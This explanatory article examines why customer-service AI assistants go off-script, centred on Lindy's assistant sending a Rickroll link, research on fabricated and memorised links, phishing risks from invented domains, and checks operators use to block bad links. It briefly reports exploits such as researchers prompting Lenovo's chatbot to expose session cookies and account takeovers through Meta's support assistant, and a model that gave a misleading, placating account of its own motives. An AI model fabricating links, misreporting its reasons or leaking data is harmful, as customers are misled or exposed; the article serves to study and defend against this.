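# Unexpected links and off-script behaviour in customer-facing AI assistants: how the failures arise and how operators contain them

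## How a customer-service assistant works and what counts as off-script

A customer-service assistant is software that answers a company's customers in the company's name, usually in a chat window. Early versions followed decision trees written by employees. Newer ones run on a large language model, a program trained on a very large body of text to generate more text. Some can also act on a customer's account, for example by issuing a refund or changing an email address. The company that deploys the assistant, called its operator, usually pays a developer such as Anthropic or OpenAI for access to a model rather than building one.

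Off-script behaviour is any reply or action the operator did not intend, whether or not the customer provoked it. Examples include linking to a page that never existed, stating a refund policy the company does not have, swearing, and resetting a password for the wrong person.

Only a minority of businesses use such assistants so far. Statistics Canada's *Analysis on artificial intelligence use by businesses in Canada* (2026), based on 9,251 responses, found that 19.2% of businesses had used AI to produce goods or deliver services in the previous twelve months. Of those, 28.2% used it for virtual agents or chat bots, which comes to about 5% of all businesses. For businesses with 100 or more employees, the same calculation gives about 14%. The question was not limited to customer service, so the share with a customer-facing assistant is probably lower. The Western Standard reported that in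 a survey for Canada's Privacy Commissioner, 16% of businesses used AI and 15% of those used it for customer service, or a little over 2% of the total.

The research firm Gartner (2026) surveyed 3,566 people in February and March 2026 and found that 7% had used a chatbot or digital assistant in their most recent contact with customer service. An earlier Gartner (2026) release on the same survey described the use of company chatbots as statistically unchanged since 2022. A small share can still mean many conversations. Intercom told SiliconANGLE (2026) that its assistant, Fin, serves more than 8,000 companies and resolves over 2 million customer queries a week.

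### The path of one message

Anthropic's *Customer support agent*, a guide for programmers, builds a small assistant for a fictional insurer called Acme. The code is short enough that a reader can trace a message through it from start to finish. Suppose a customer asks for a quote for her electric car.

The program starts every conversation with a system prompt, which contains the operator's standing instructions to the model. Acme's system prompt names the assistant Eva, lists the insurance products, gives opening hours and a telephone number, shows five sample exchanges and ends with five rules, one of which forbids promises that the assistant has no authority to make. The customer doesn't see this text. The model keeps no memory from one call to the next, so the program resends the system prompt and the whole conversation each time the customer writes.

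The five rules that Anthropic labels "guardrails" are more text for the model to read, and the model may fail to follow them. A guardrail in the stricter sense is a check outside the model that can block, change or redirect the model's input or output.

Acme's product descriptions fit inside the prompt, but a large company's help pages often do not, or they make every reply slow and expensive. The usual remedy is retrieval, in which the program searches the operator's documents for relevant passages and adds them to the prompt before the model answers. The search commonly turns each passage into a long list of numbers, with similar lists for passages with similar meanings, and then picks the passages closest to the question. Intercom's *The Fin AI Engine* describes Fin as searching past conversations, help-centre articles, PDFs and web pages that the operator has approved as accurate. The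 search itself measures closeness of meaning, not whether a passage is still true.

The model then writes its reply in small pieces of text, each a word or part of a word. It calculates from all the text so far how likely each possible piece is to come next. The program adds one of the likelier pieces to the reply, and the calculation repeats with the longer text. After "Our business hours are Monday to", with Acme's hours in the prompt, "Friday" is close to certain. If the customer asks about Saturday opening at a branch that the prompt never mentions, some continuation will still be the likeliest. It may be a sentence saying that the assistant has no information, because training makes such sentences likelier in such places, or it may be a time of day, given in the same confident style. Uri Gal, a professor of business information systems, similarly says in the University of Sydney's *Woolworths'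 AI agent rambled about its 'mother'* (2026) that a language model has no access to today's prices unless someone connects it to a live database.

The model generates a web address piece by piece in the same way. In its guide, Anthropic asks operators to aim for relevant links or sources in 80% of the conversations where they would help, but the sample prompt contains no web address. Unless retrieval supplies one, the model itself generates any link that Eva gives.

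For the insurance quote, the assistant needs a real figure rather than plausible text, so the operator has described a tool to the model, which is a software function the assistant can call. Acme's tool calculates a monthly premium from the car's make, model, year and mileage and the driver's age. Eva asks the customer for these details, and the model then writes a structured request instead of a reply. Acme's program, rather than the model, reads the request and runs the function. The program then adds the result to the conversation and calls the model again to put the figure into a sentence.

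A tool gate is ordinary program code that can be placed between the request and the function to check a rule before a tool call runs. Acme's code has only a minimal one, which stops with an error if the model names a tool other than the quote calculator. It does not check who the customer is or whether the details make sense. Those missing checks matter little for a quote but would matter a good deal for a refund.

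In Anthropic's demonstration, the finished text goes straight to the customer's screen, but commercial systems add checks. According to Intercom, Fin first screens the customer's message for irrelevant questions, requests for confidential information and signs of malice. A check for requests outside the assistant's job is called a scope filter. Fin then checks whether the message calls for a fixed procedure, such as the one for complaints, or an answer that the operator wrote in advance. Once the model has produced a reply, Fin tests whether it answers the question and whether the operator's own content supports it. The second test is a grounding check. If a message or reply fails at any stage, Fin tells the customer that it cannot answer and passes the conversation to a human employee, a step called a handoff. Intercom concludes that customers can always trust Fin's answers, but its description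 gives no error rate for any of these checks.

Engineers arrange the steps in different ways. *ShopEase* (2026), a research prototype, screens the query and then checks whether a handoff is needed before it writes a reply, so only one review step follows the reply. The deployed system in *Evidence-in-the-Loop* (2026) runs its filter for risky links separately from retrieval, so the filter should keep working when retrieval goes wrong. It also logs every turn in a trace, the stored record of a conversation, including what the program retrieved and which tools it called.

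*From Monolithic Blending to Agentic Orchestration* (2026) describes another production system, which splits the work between two models. A large model plans, calls tools and decides on handoffs, while a smaller one writes the reply from information that other software has already validated. The engineers made the change partly because, when one model did everything in a single pass, they found it hard to tell where a wrong item or an unsupported promise of action had come from.

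### What came out, and where it came from

An off-script reply can be described by what reached the customer (a link, a factual claim, an out-of-place tone or subject, or an action) or by what caused it. The same kind of output can have quite different causes.

| Where it came from | Example | What came out |
|---|---|---|
| The model invented it | The assistant of Lindy, a software company, sent a customer a link that nobody had given it | Link |
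| A source was wrong | Olive, the assistant of the Australian supermarket chain Woolworths, misquoted prices, possibly from outdated data | Claim |
| An employee wrote it | Olive talked about its "mother", apparently from scripts several years old | Tone or subject |
| A user drew it out | The chatbot of the parcel firm DPD wrote a poem against DPD and swore, both at a customer's request | Tone or subject |
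| A check was missing | Attackers took over accounts through Meta's support assistant | Action |

The Woolworths and DPD examples come from Gal's article for the University of Sydney. In a sense, every row involves a missing check, since something always reached the customer. The last row is for cases where ordinary code should have refused the request itself, regardless of how well the model wrote.

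Operators can judge the likely harm of a failure from the output, but they need to know its origin to decide where to start the repair. A grounding check compares a reply with the retrieved text, so it can catch a price that the model made up, but it will pass a wrong price that the model copied from an old page. A better model would not have helped with lines that an employee had typed into a decision tree years before. A stricter system prompt does not fix a tool that runs for anyone who asks.

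Some cases have two causes. In *3 Times Customer Chatbots Went Rogue*, a sponsored article, Mitchell (2025) describes how security researchers used a message of about 400 characters to get Lenovo's chatbot to expose session cookies, the small files that keep a user logged in. The researchers prompted the reply, and no check on the output stopped it.

The cause of many well-known failures is unknown. New York City's chatbot for small businesses told shop owners that they could refuse cash, which city law forbids. Press accounts establish that the claim was wrong, but not whether the error came from the model or from a poor source. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) attributes this gap to the public databases of AI failures, which mostly hold high-level information from news articles and voluntary reports. This information is enough to sort cases into broad types, but rarely enough to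 find a cause.

### Why published cases give no failure rate

The same databases are a tempting place to look for how often assistants fail, and they cannot answer that question either. Santoro (2026), in *The Denominator Problem in AI Governance*, puts the difficulty in terms of a fraction. The count of failures is the numerator, the number of occasions on which a failure could have happened is the denominator, and a rate needs both. For self-driving cars regulators have the denominator, because they know the miles driven. For most other uses of AI they do not. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, observe that outsiders rarely know how many conversations take place with a given system, and that a raw count mixes three quantities. For assistants, the relation looks like this:

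published cases = conversations × share that go wrong × share of failures that get published

The same number of press stories can result from very different failure rates. In a hypothetical example, an assistant has 100 million conversations a year, roughly Fin's reported volume, and ten embarrassing stories appear in the press. If one failure in ten becomes a story, there were 100 failures, or one in a million conversations. If one failure in 100,000 becomes a story, there were a million failures, or one in a hundred conversations.

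The share of failures that gets published varies greatly by type of failure. Mengesha and colleagues describe a series of filters. Someone has to notice the harm, recognise it as an AI failure, record it and report it, and then a database has to pick up the report and find that it fits. Their example of a case very likely to get through is a US chatbot whose shocking output goes viral and draws a statement from the company. A chatbot that gives the wrong deadline for returning a pair of shoes will usually be filtered out early, because the customer may never learn that the deadline was wrong, or may put it down to ordinary bad service. Some lists are explicit about this selection. *AI Gone Wrong* (Mousicos, 2023), a running list on the website Tech.co, collects errors that "have made the news".

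A database entry also doesn't correspond to a fixed number of incidents. When Mengesha and colleagues wrote, the AI Incident Database, which collects reports from volunteers, held 1,460 incidents. The monitor run by the OECD, an intergovernmental body, held 9,218 incidents and 5,312 hazards, meaning events that could have led to harm. The OECD's software groups news articles in four-day windows, so it can count a story twice if newspapers cover it again a week later. Undercounts can be much larger. In a case study on chatbots and self-harm, the researchers found 12 matching entries for 2025 in the AI Incident Database and estimated that these represented between 10,014 and 110,025 cases.

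Mengesha and colleagues argue that trends are safer to rely on than totals as long as the biases stay stable, but there is reason to doubt that they do. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) identifies two opposing pressures on the AI Incident Database. Public attention to AI brings in more reports, while growing familiarity makes each incident less newsworthy. A falling count of chatbot stories could therefore mean that chatbots have improved or that editors have lost interest.

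Mandatory reporting does not fill the gap, because the few laws that existed as of May 2026 left the vast majority of AI deployments outside any reporting scheme, according to Mengesha and colleagues' survey of the rules. Published cases prove that a kind of failure happens and give a minimum count, but they don't give a rate. *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems* (2026) describes the deploying organisation's own audit data, including near misses (failures that a check caught in time), as the most direct source for a rate. An operator that stores its traces can estimate the rate, because it can count its conversations and review a random sample of them for replies that went wrong.

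## How an assistant comes to send a link nobody gave it

Lindy sells software for building AI assistants and uses one of its own to answer support emails. In August 2024 a customer asked for video tutorials. The assistant replied with a link under the words "comprehensive video tutorial", according to PC Gamer's *I can't decide whether I want this AI customer service chatbot Rickrolling*. The company had no video tutorials, and the link opened the music video for Rick Astley's 1987 song "Never Gonna Give You Up". Internet users have tricked each other into opening that video since 2007, a prank called Rickrolling.

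Flo Crivello, Lindy's founder, gave more details in a later podcast interview, Latent Space's *Agents @ Work*. Lindy's staff check the assistant's emails after it sends them. This one surprised them, so they clicked the link, and they sent a correction before the customer had opened the first email. Crivello then searched the company's logs for earlier cases. He fixed the fault by adding one line to the system prompt, telling the assistant not to Rickroll people. The line applied to every assistant on Lindy's platform because they all run with that prompt, as Crivello explained in remarks reprinted in Futurism's *Literally f\*cking Rickrolling our customers* (2024).

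Accounts differ on how often it had happened. Digital Watch's *AI quirks lead to Rickroll incident* reports two cases in all, and AIM Research's *Lindy AI Wants to Replace Your Assistant And Maybe Your Job* reports two in millions of responses. On the podcast, Crivello recalled that the log search had found "three or four other instances", which would bring the total to four or five. He prefaced that figure with "I think", and the lower figure seems to come from him as well.

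Either way, Rickrolls were rare among all replies. If the assistants had sent two million replies, two cases would be one in a million and five would be one in 400,000. But most replies had no reason to contain a video link. A more useful denominator would be the number of customers who asked for a video when the assistant had no link to give, which Lindy has not published. The count also leaves out other made-up links, such as links to videos that never existed, which the assistant may also have sent.

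### From a promised video to a working address

Futurism quotes Crivello as explaining that the model predicts the most likely next piece of text. After a promise to send a video, that is a YouTube address, and after the start of a YouTube address, it is whatever most often follows. The last step is much harder than the others, so it helps to consider them separately.

The customer's email assumed that tutorials existed. Companies that are asked for their tutorials usually have some, so most such replies in the training text presumably begin by agreeing. An agreeable opening was therefore likely unless something in the prompt discouraged it. Once the reply contained a promise of a video, a link naturally came next. The first part of a YouTube address is the same for every video, so the model was unlikely to get that part wrong.

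The address then ends in a code of eleven characters that identifies the video. Ethan Zuckerman, a researcher at the University of Massachusetts Amherst, explains the format in *How big is YouTube?* (2023). Each of the first ten characters can be any of 64 letters, digits and symbols, and the last can take only 16 values:

64¹⁰ × 16 = 2⁶⁴ ≈ 1.8 × 10¹⁹ possible codes

*One Platform, Four Languages* (McGrady, Zheng and Zuckerman, 2025) estimates that YouTube has almost 15 billion videos, so a random code would lead to a real video about once in 1.2 billion tries. Zuckerman's team had earlier guessed codes by computer to estimate the site's size. According to TechSpot's *YouTube by the numbers*, they tried more than 18 trillion addresses and found just over 10,000 videos, or roughly one in 1.8 billion.

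A model that has learned only what the codes in video links look like will write one that looks right but leads nowhere. Users of an older OpenAI model described this in a forum thread, *Why doesn't text-davinci-003 return valid YouTube or TikTok video hyperlinks?*. One had asked for a video explaining multiplication to schoolchildren and kept getting error pages. Models also make up addresses for pages that do exist. Nieman Lab, which covers the news industry, reported in 2024 that ChatGPT was doing this for some of Business Insider's biggest investigations.

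Lindy's link worked, so the model is very unlikely to have guessed the code in it. Either the link was in the prompt or a retrieved document, or the model had memorised it in training. Crivello mentions no document containing the link, though the conversation trace would show whether there was one. Memorisation is more plausible, because people had been pasting this address into forums, comments and code for well over a decade. One reply in the forum thread gives the exact address as an example of what a model might produce.

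Repetition matters because the model writes the code in several pieces, and the chance of getting the whole code right is the product of the chances for each piece. If the code takes six pieces and the model gives each correct piece a probability of 95%, it will complete the code 74% of the time. For a little-known video, where each correct piece might have a one in a thousand chance, the chance of completing the code is one in 10¹⁸. A host of the Latent Space podcast wondered whether the famous code was common enough to be a single piece in the model's vocabulary, but decided it probably wasn't.

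### What research on memorised strings adds

A memorised link is a real address that the model reproduces from its training text, whether or not it suits the conversation. It differs from a fabricated link, which the model makes up, and it may still work, unlike a stale link.

Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models*, showed that models can reproduce links from their training data, even ones nobody could guess. The training data of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, included a page that listed many links to the discussion site Reddit. Each link contained a random six-character code, and the page repeated some links far more often than others. The researchers gave the model the text that came before the links, let it write 10,000 continuations and looked for exact matches. The largest version of GPT-2 reproduced every link that the page repeated 33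 times or more, but none of the listed examples that occurred 17 times or fewer. A version about a quarter of the size reproduced only some links, and the smallest reproduced none.

The Rickroll address must have far more than 33 copies on the public web, and the models behind today's assistants are much larger than GPT-2. *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* (2022) found that, in another family of models, a tenfold increase in size raised the share of test passages a model could recite by 19 percentage points. *The Landscape of Memorization in LLMs* (2025), a survey, says that verbatim recall often arises from heavy duplication. *Extracting alignment data in open models* (2025) cites work that questions whether exact repetition is the only driver, but the answer matters little for a link this widely copied.

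The Reddit result came from quite different conditions than the Lindy case. The researchers prompted the model with the exact words that preceded a link in its training data, and counted the link as memorised if it appeared at least once in 10,000 attempts. Lindy's assistant produced its link while writing an ordinary support email.

The wording of a prompt can greatly affect what a model recalls. When Carlini and colleagues prompted GPT-2 with the first digits of pi, it continued correctly for 25 digits, but it got 799 right when they put the words "pi is" in front. This sensitivity could explain why Lindy found only a handful of Rickrolls, because most requests for a video may not have led the model to that address. It also means that failing to reproduce the email with a slightly different prompt would prove little.

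### How to test the explanation

Crivello and the podcast hosts offered their explanation after the event, and nobody appears to have tested it on the model that wrote the email. Such a test would not be difficult. Kuchnik and colleagues (2022), in *Validating Large Language Models with ReLM*, had GPT-2 complete web addresses from their opening characters and then requested each page to see whether it existed. *Replicating ReLM Results* (2025) repeated the exercise and got many duplicates when the generated text was short and nonsense when it was long. A live page is generally weak evidence of memorisation, since a model might guess a company's home page from its name, but a working YouTube link is strong evidence because guessing a video's code almost never works.

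Lindy could run a version of this test by giving the same model the original email and the system prompt as it stood before the repair, generating, say, 10,000 replies, and sorting the links into Rickrolls, other working videos and dead addresses. If the memorisation explanation is right, most of the working links should go to widely copied videos. Finding no Rickrolls in 10,000 replies would not refute it, since the true rate could still be as high as about 3 in 10,000.

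A second set of runs would change one thing at a time. In one, the customer would ask whether tutorials exist instead of asking for them. In another, the prompt would include a genuine tutorial link, and in a third it would state that the company has no videos. If Crivello's account is correct, Rickrolls should become rarer in all three. Where the developer gives access to the model's probabilities, the engineers could also supply the reply up to the start of the code and see how likely each next piece is. This would take far fewer runs.

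### Whether the model was joking

The assistant could have reproduced a prank without aiming to amuse anyone. The web has many examples of people promising one thing and linking to a Rick Astley video, and a model could have learned the whole pattern, including the promise. Many people first thought the assistant was playing a prank, but PC Gamer rejected that idea on the grounds that irony needs self-awareness, which AI lacks. PC Gamer's argument rests on an assumption, and reproducing a learned pattern wouldn't require self-awareness anyway.

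An experiment could test whether the pattern of the prank contributes anything beyond memorisation of the address. It would compare the Astley link with a link to another video that appears about as often on the web but isn't used for pranks. If the number of copies explains everything, the assistant should send both links about equally often after promising a tutorial. If it sends the Astley link much more often, the pattern of the prank is also contributing.

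Asking the model is a poor substitute, as a later case shows. Outlier's *I asked an AI for a cat video. It rickrolled me* (2025) describes an employee drafting a newsletter who asked an unreleased model called Nimbus to include "a cat video or something" and got the Astley video. When asked whether it was aware that it had Rickrolled the employee, the model replied that the link was "a playful nod to internet culture". But the question had already called the link a Rickroll, which made an apology for a joke a likely reply. The model's written reasoning before this reply was a four-step plan for smoothing things over, and it later identified a different video as the one it had sent. Its account of its own motives is therefore very weak evidence that it meant the link as a joke.

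In another case, the user litchralee reposted a complaint on a humour forum, apparently written by the technology writer Mike Masnick, that Anthropic's coding assistant Claude Code had built a dummy web page with two video links, both of them Rickrolls. The joke theory is a little more plausible here, because programmers do put this video in placeholder pages for fun, and the model may have learned to do the same from their code.

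Both cases are anecdotes, and neither gives a rate. PC Gamer also raised the suspicion that Lindy staged the incident for publicity. Lindy did get publicity, and the public evidence for the incident is Crivello's own account and screen recording. But if other companies' models send the same link without being asked, as these cases suggest, Lindy had no need to fake it.

### Three conditions that had to coincide

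Memorisation explains why the customer got a Rick Astley video rather than an error page, but not why the assistant sent a bad link. That required three conditions: the customer assumed something false, the assistant had no real link to offer, and nothing checked the reply before it went out.

The false assumption that Lindy had video tutorials made a correct link impossible. The assistant should have said that there were none, but a model that simply continues the conversation may not do so. Willison (2024), in *Nilay Patel reports a hallucinated ChatGPT summary of his own article*, describes a similar case. Patel, the editor of The Verge, gave ChatGPT the address of one of his articles and asked for a summary. The Verge blocks ChatGPT from opening its pages, so the request assumed an ability that ChatGPT lacked. ChatGPT invented a summary, and Willison remarks that it should have replied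 that it could not open the page.

An assistant can also send a bad link when the user's assumption is true. Business Insider's investigations and cat videos both existed, so a correct link was possible, but the model had to produce it from memory, which works only for the most copied addresses. For an operator, the lack of a supplied link therefore matters more than the false assumption, since it affects reasonable requests as well as mistaken ones. Lindy has since made tutorials and put them in an online academy, so the customer's assumption is now true, but this helps the assistant only if the prompt or the retrieved text contains the addresses.

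The line that Crivello added to the system prompt does neither of these things. It makes one wrong address less likely, but the model can still complete the sentence with another, which could well be a code that leads nowhere. Crivello considers the problem fixed across all assistants, and for Rickrolls it may be, but he has not reported whether the assistants went on to send other made-up links. Lindy's redesigned product addresses the cause more directly because it can force a search of the help pages before every reply.

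The third condition was that nobody checked messages before they were sent. Staff read the email only afterwards, and the correction arrived in time only because an email can sit unopened for a while. In a chat window, the customer would have seen the link at once. The earlier cases were apparently found only through the log search, so on Crivello's higher count, staff had caught one Rickroll in four or five by reading the messages.

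A program that tests only for dead links would have let the Rickroll through, because its address works. Working links can also be harmful. Landymore (2026), in *AI Chatbots Won't Stop Recommending Scam Websites to People Trying to Shop*, reports that leading chatbots still show shoppers sites that impersonate real retailers. A program that compared the link with the addresses Lindy had given its assistant would have stopped the email, because the Astley video was presumably not among them.

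## How often links are wrong and how to check one before sending

Lindy counted only the links to one famous video in its logs. Researchers measure how often models give bad links of any kind by collecting links in bulk and opening them. The largest studies so far cover assistants that search the open web and cite what they find, not customer-service chats. An operator therefore can't use the results to estimate its own failure rate, but it can learn which kinds of bad link to expect and which checks would catch them.

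### Rates for research questions

Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, tested links from answers to two sets of research questions. For the first, DRBench, they used another team's collection of answers to 100 questions in Chinese and English, and checked those from ten models and agents from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic. For the second, ExpertQA, they put questions by experts in 32 fields to three newer models. They counted a link as dead if the site returned an error or did not respond, unless the site seemed to be blocking automated visitors.

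On DRBench, 5% to 18% of links were dead, depending on the model, and the researchers classed 3% to 13% of all links as fabricated. On ExpertQA, 8.2% of 168,021 links were dead. The fabricated range comes only from DRBench and is based on 23,269 links, the sum of the researchers' counts for the ten models. They give a total of 53,090, which probably includes models they left out of the analysis. Some of the samples are small. GPT-4.1's rate of 5.4%, for example, comes from about 18 bad links out of 336.

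The 13% figure is for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro deep research agent, which searches the web in many steps before it writes a long report. It gave an average of 113 links per question, of which about 15 were fabricated. OpenAI's deep research agent does the same kind of work, but only 3.5% of its links were fabricated. Rao and colleagues suggest that OpenAI's software may allow only links to pages that the agent has opened, though they could not confirm this from outside. If they are right, the difference comes from a restriction that any operator could copy.

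The researchers classed every dead link from four other OpenAI models as invented rather than stale. That pattern would fit models that write addresses from memory even though they can search.

For the ExpertQA figure, the researchers took links from the search tools' records rather than from the text of the answers, so a dead link mostly means that a search index listed a page that no longer opened. The rate ranged by model from 4.2% for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 9.4% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, and by subject from 5.4% for business questions to 11.4% for theology.

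All these rates are per link, so a reply with several links is more likely to include a bad one. If 3% of links are bad and a reply contains three, the chance of at least one bad link is 1 − 0.97³, or about 9%.

### Telling a fabricated link from a stale one

Stale and fabricated links both lead the customer to an error page, but they need different fixes. An operator fixes stale links by updating its documents, and prevents fabricated ones by no longer letting the model compose addresses. To tell them apart, Rao and colleagues looked up each dead link in the Wayback Machine, a public archive of saved web pages. If the archive held a copy from any date, the page had once existed, so the link was stale. If it held none, they classed the link as fabricated.

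They call the resulting rates conservative lower bounds, meaning that the true rates are if anything higher. The archive test itself pushes the other way. The Wayback Machine has not saved every page, so a real page that it missed, and that has since disappeared, counts as fabricated:

measured fabrications = invented addresses + vanished pages the archive never saved − invented addresses the archive happens to hold

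In a hypothetical batch of 100 dead links, 40 are fabricated and 60 once worked. If the archive holds 80% of the pages that once worked, it lacks the other 12, so the test counts 52 links as fabricated instead of 40.

Rao and colleagues acknowledge this error in a footnote, but elsewhere they wrongly say that gaps in the archive cause fabricated links to be counted as stale. A fabricated link is counted as stale only if the archive holds a copy of its address, which can happen if the site once showed its home page at any address a visitor requested.

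Their other argument concerns links to sites that block automated visitors, which the researchers did not count as dead, although some may be. When they opened a sample in a real browser, 99.7% of the pages that had refused access were live or behind a barrier such as a paywall, so leaving these links out missed very few dead ones. The main study did count links with failed connections as dead, but about half of those in the sample were not, which suggests an overcount.

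The method also undercounts invented addresses, because any that happen to open are never checked against the archive. Since there are errors in both directions, 3% to 13% is better read as an estimate than as a minimum.

A newer study helps to estimate the archive error. In *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents*, Amani, Lee and colleagues (2026) collected 171,264 conversations donated by 613 users of ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and DeepSeek. They ran a similar archive test on the links in the replies and also had a record of what each search had returned. Of the 159,580 links in ChatGPT's replies that came from its search results, the test classed 2.0% as fabricated, compared with 1.7% for DeepSeek, 1.1% for Claude and 0.3% for Grok.

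Amani and colleagues take this to mean that fabrication is rare but also affects links from search. A simpler reading is that the test mislabels some real pages, because a model has not invented an address that its search tool returned. ChatGPT gave 8,930 links that were not in its search results, and the test classed only 1.0% of them as fabricated. If the test measured invention, those links should have had a higher rate than the links from search. Many of them went to Wikipedia, which the archive presumably covers well.

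An error of one or two percentage points could explain much of the 3% that Rao and colleagues found for two Claude models, but little of the 13% at the top of the range. The comparison is rough because Amani and colleagues counted only links where the site explicitly reported a missing page.

### Rates in everyday chats, with and without search

The donated conversations are the best evidence available on how often links are wrong in ordinary use of a chat assistant with web search. Fabricated and stale links together made up 3.6% of ChatGPT's search-derived links and 0.5% of Grok's. Another 8% to 10% gave no clear result, usually because a site blocked the test or did not respond in time.

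An industry study found rates of a similar order of magnitude. Law (2025) reports in *New Study* that Ahrefs, which sells search-marketing tools, checked 16 million distinct addresses cited by six assistants. Of the links ChatGPT cited, 2.38% led to a missing page, compared with a baseline of 0.84%. Of the links people clicked, 1.01% did, compared with 0.15%. These figures don't separate fabricated links from stale ones, but the gap from the baseline suggests that ordinary link decay is only part of the cause.

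The rates are far higher without search. Varga (2026), in *Per-Entity Bias Mapping for AI Visibility*, asked two models with no search tool about 100 Hungarian companies, using questions that demanded a web address or document number. Of the 2,062 sources the models gave, 946 (46%) failed the check. That figure is somewhat too high, because Varga counted every response other than a success code as a fabrication, including 155 from sites that refused access or rejected the request. If those 155 are not counted as failures, the rate is 38%. In a small pilot on two of the companies, 7% of 123 citations failed when they came from Perplexity, a search engine that looks pages up before it answers.

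Given the same demand for sources, Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave 1,881, of which 48% failed, while GPT-4o gave only 181, of which 22% failed. GPT-4o often declined to name a source for lesser-known companies. A support assistant is in much the same position as these models when its system prompt tells it always to include a helpful link but it has none to give. The operator should let it answer without a link in that case.

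### Real domains with invented pages

A web address has a domain, the name a company registers, and usually a path, which identifies a page on the site. Most fabricated links combine a real domain with an invented path. In Varga's test, 68.5% of the failed sources were on domains that responded, and half of all failures were page-not-found errors. About half of those errors came from the websites of Hungarian regulators and courts.

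*Phantom Squatting*, a June 2026 report by Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, describes a much larger test with similar results. The team sent 685,339 prompts about 913 brands to two small models. About 37% of the 2.1 million addresses in the replies led nowhere. Only 10.8% of those had a wholly invented domain. The rest had an invented path on a real domain or an invented prefix in front of one, such as "billing" before a company's real web name. The team designed its prompts to exploit known weaknesses of models, so the 37% is a poor guide to how often this happens with ordinary questions.

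A support assistant is therefore most likely to fabricate a link to a plausible page on the operator's own website, such as a returns form that doesn't exist. The customer gets an error page and may think less of the company. Invented domains are rarer but can do much more damage.

### Login pages and unregistered domains

An invented domain matters most when a user asks where to log in. In *Large Language Models (LLMs) Are Falling for Phishing Scams*, the security company Netcraft describes a 2025 test in which its researchers asked models of the GPT-4.1 family where to log in to 50 well-known brands. The prompts were ordinary requests, such as one from a user who had lost a bookmark.

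The headline result is that 34% of the addresses did not belong to the brand. The opening of Netcraft's article presents this as a share of 131 hostnames, and Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Models Mislead Users on Login URLs* repeated it in that form. A hostname is a full web name, including any prefix such as "login", so one domain can have several. Netcraft's own breakdown settles the question, because the 131 hostnames belonged to 97 domains and the percentages fit only the smaller number:

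| Who controlled the domain | Domains | Share of 97 |
|---|---|---|
| The right brand | 64 | 66% |
| Nobody, or a site with no active content | 28 | 29% |
| An unrelated business | 5 | 5% |

The 34% is therefore 33 domains out of 97. It isn't a share of answers either, because Netcraft counted each domain once, however often the models gave it. Suppose a model gives a bank's real domain in nine replies and a wrong one in the tenth. Half of the distinct domains are then wrong, but only a tenth of the replies are. Netcraft's data don't support its warning that more than one in three users could land on a site the brand doesn't own. Netcraft sells services that detect fraudulent websites and have them taken down, and it advertises those services at the end of the article.

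The test shows that ordinary login questions can produce domains that nobody controls. Anyone can register such a domain cheaply within minutes and put a copy of the company's login page on it. If the company's own assistant gives customers the address, they have little reason to doubt it. Security software that relies on lists of known fraudulent sites won't flag the site at first, because a new domain has no record. Netcraft's group of 28 includes parked domains, which already have an owner, so an attacker could have registered fewer than 28 immediately.

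Models tend to invent the same domains repeatedly, so an attacker could also find out in advance which ones to buy. Unit 42 reports that on 8 March 2026 both of its models produced a domain resembling that of a national postal service's online marketplace. Someone registered the domain 23 days later and used it to collect customers' payment details. In another case, an attacker registered a postal-themed domain 51 days after the models invented it and used it to spread a malicious Android app.

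These cases show that models and criminals arrive at the same names, but not that the criminals got the names from a model or that an assistant sent any victim to the sites. A brand name followed by "login" or "app" is an obvious choice for a fraudster, and an attacker had registered one of Unit 42's other examples eleven months before the team's software produced it. The report's estimate that about 250,000 invented domains remain free to register is doubtful, because by its own breakdown only about 87,600 of the dead addresses had an unregistered domain. Palo Alto Networks, like Netcraft, sells protection against the threat it describes.

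Netcraft advises against relying on buying up the invented domains, because the possible variations are endless. An operator knows which domains are its own, so it can more simply block links to any others.

### Four ways to check a link

Gal Moyal of the firm Noma Security told Infosecurity Magazine that common practices are enough to vet any reply containing a link. That is largely true for an operator, which can list every page it wants customers to see, whereas Rao and colleagues needed an archive to guess whether a page had ever existed. But each common check lets some bad links through.

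A **domain allowlist** is a list of domains that the operator has approved. The program extracts every link from the reply and checks its domain against the list. If the program only looks for the company's name somewhere in the address, it will accept a fraudulent domain that contains the name. Done properly, the check is fast and stops invented domains, but it accepts any path on an approved domain, and most fabricated links are invented paths on approved domains.

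An allowlist also gives weak protection on sites where anyone can publish. Netcraft found that Perplexity, when asked for the Wells Fargo login page, put a fake page hosted on Google Sites at the top of its answer. Google Sites is a free service for building web pages, so the fake page's domain belonged to Google. Similarly, an operator that approves YouTube because its own tutorials are there also approves every other video on YouTube, including the one that Lindy's assistant sent.

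**Liveness test.** The program requests the page and reads the status code that the server returns. Code 200 means success and 404 means that the page does not exist. Rao and colleagues released a short program for this purpose, and PyPI's *urlhealth* page, in the public catalogue of Python software, sets out its rule:

| Response | Label |
|---|---|
| 200 | Live |
| 404, with a copy in the Wayback Machine | Dead (the page once existed) |
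| 404, with no copy | Likely hallucinated |
| Any other code, or no connection | Unknown |

The last row matters for login links because an unregistered domain has no server to return a 404, so the connection fails and urlhealth labels the link "unknown". An operator that blocked only links labelled "likely hallucinated" would let through links to unregistered domains, which are the most dangerous kind. A support assistant should send a link only if the result is "live".

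A liveness test can't show whether a link leads to the right page. Some sites return code 200 even for addresses that don't exist, and show the visitor their home page or an error message. A fraudulent login page also passes the test once it is online.

In **exact matching against supplied links**, the program keeps a list of the addresses the model received from the operator's system prompt, documents and tools during the conversation. It lets a link through only if the whole address is on that list. This blocks any link the model composed or remembered, whether or not the page exists.

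The program should not count addresses in the customer's own messages as supplied, or a customer who pastes a suspicious link and asks whether it is genuine could get it back with the company's apparent approval. It should ignore harmless differences, such as a slash at the end, so that it doesn't reject good links. It also has to compare the address that a link opens, because the visible text can show something else. If the chat window displays replies while the model is still writing, the program must hold back each address until it is complete.

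However, exact matching does not catch errors in the list itself. If staff have deleted a help article but its text is still in the retrieval index, the old address is on the list and passes.

**Identifiers in place of addresses.** The program gives each supplied link a short label and shows the model only the label and a description of the page. It asks the model to write the label where a link belongs, and ordinary code replaces the label with the stored address. If the model writes a label that doesn't exist, the program has no address to insert and can drop the label.

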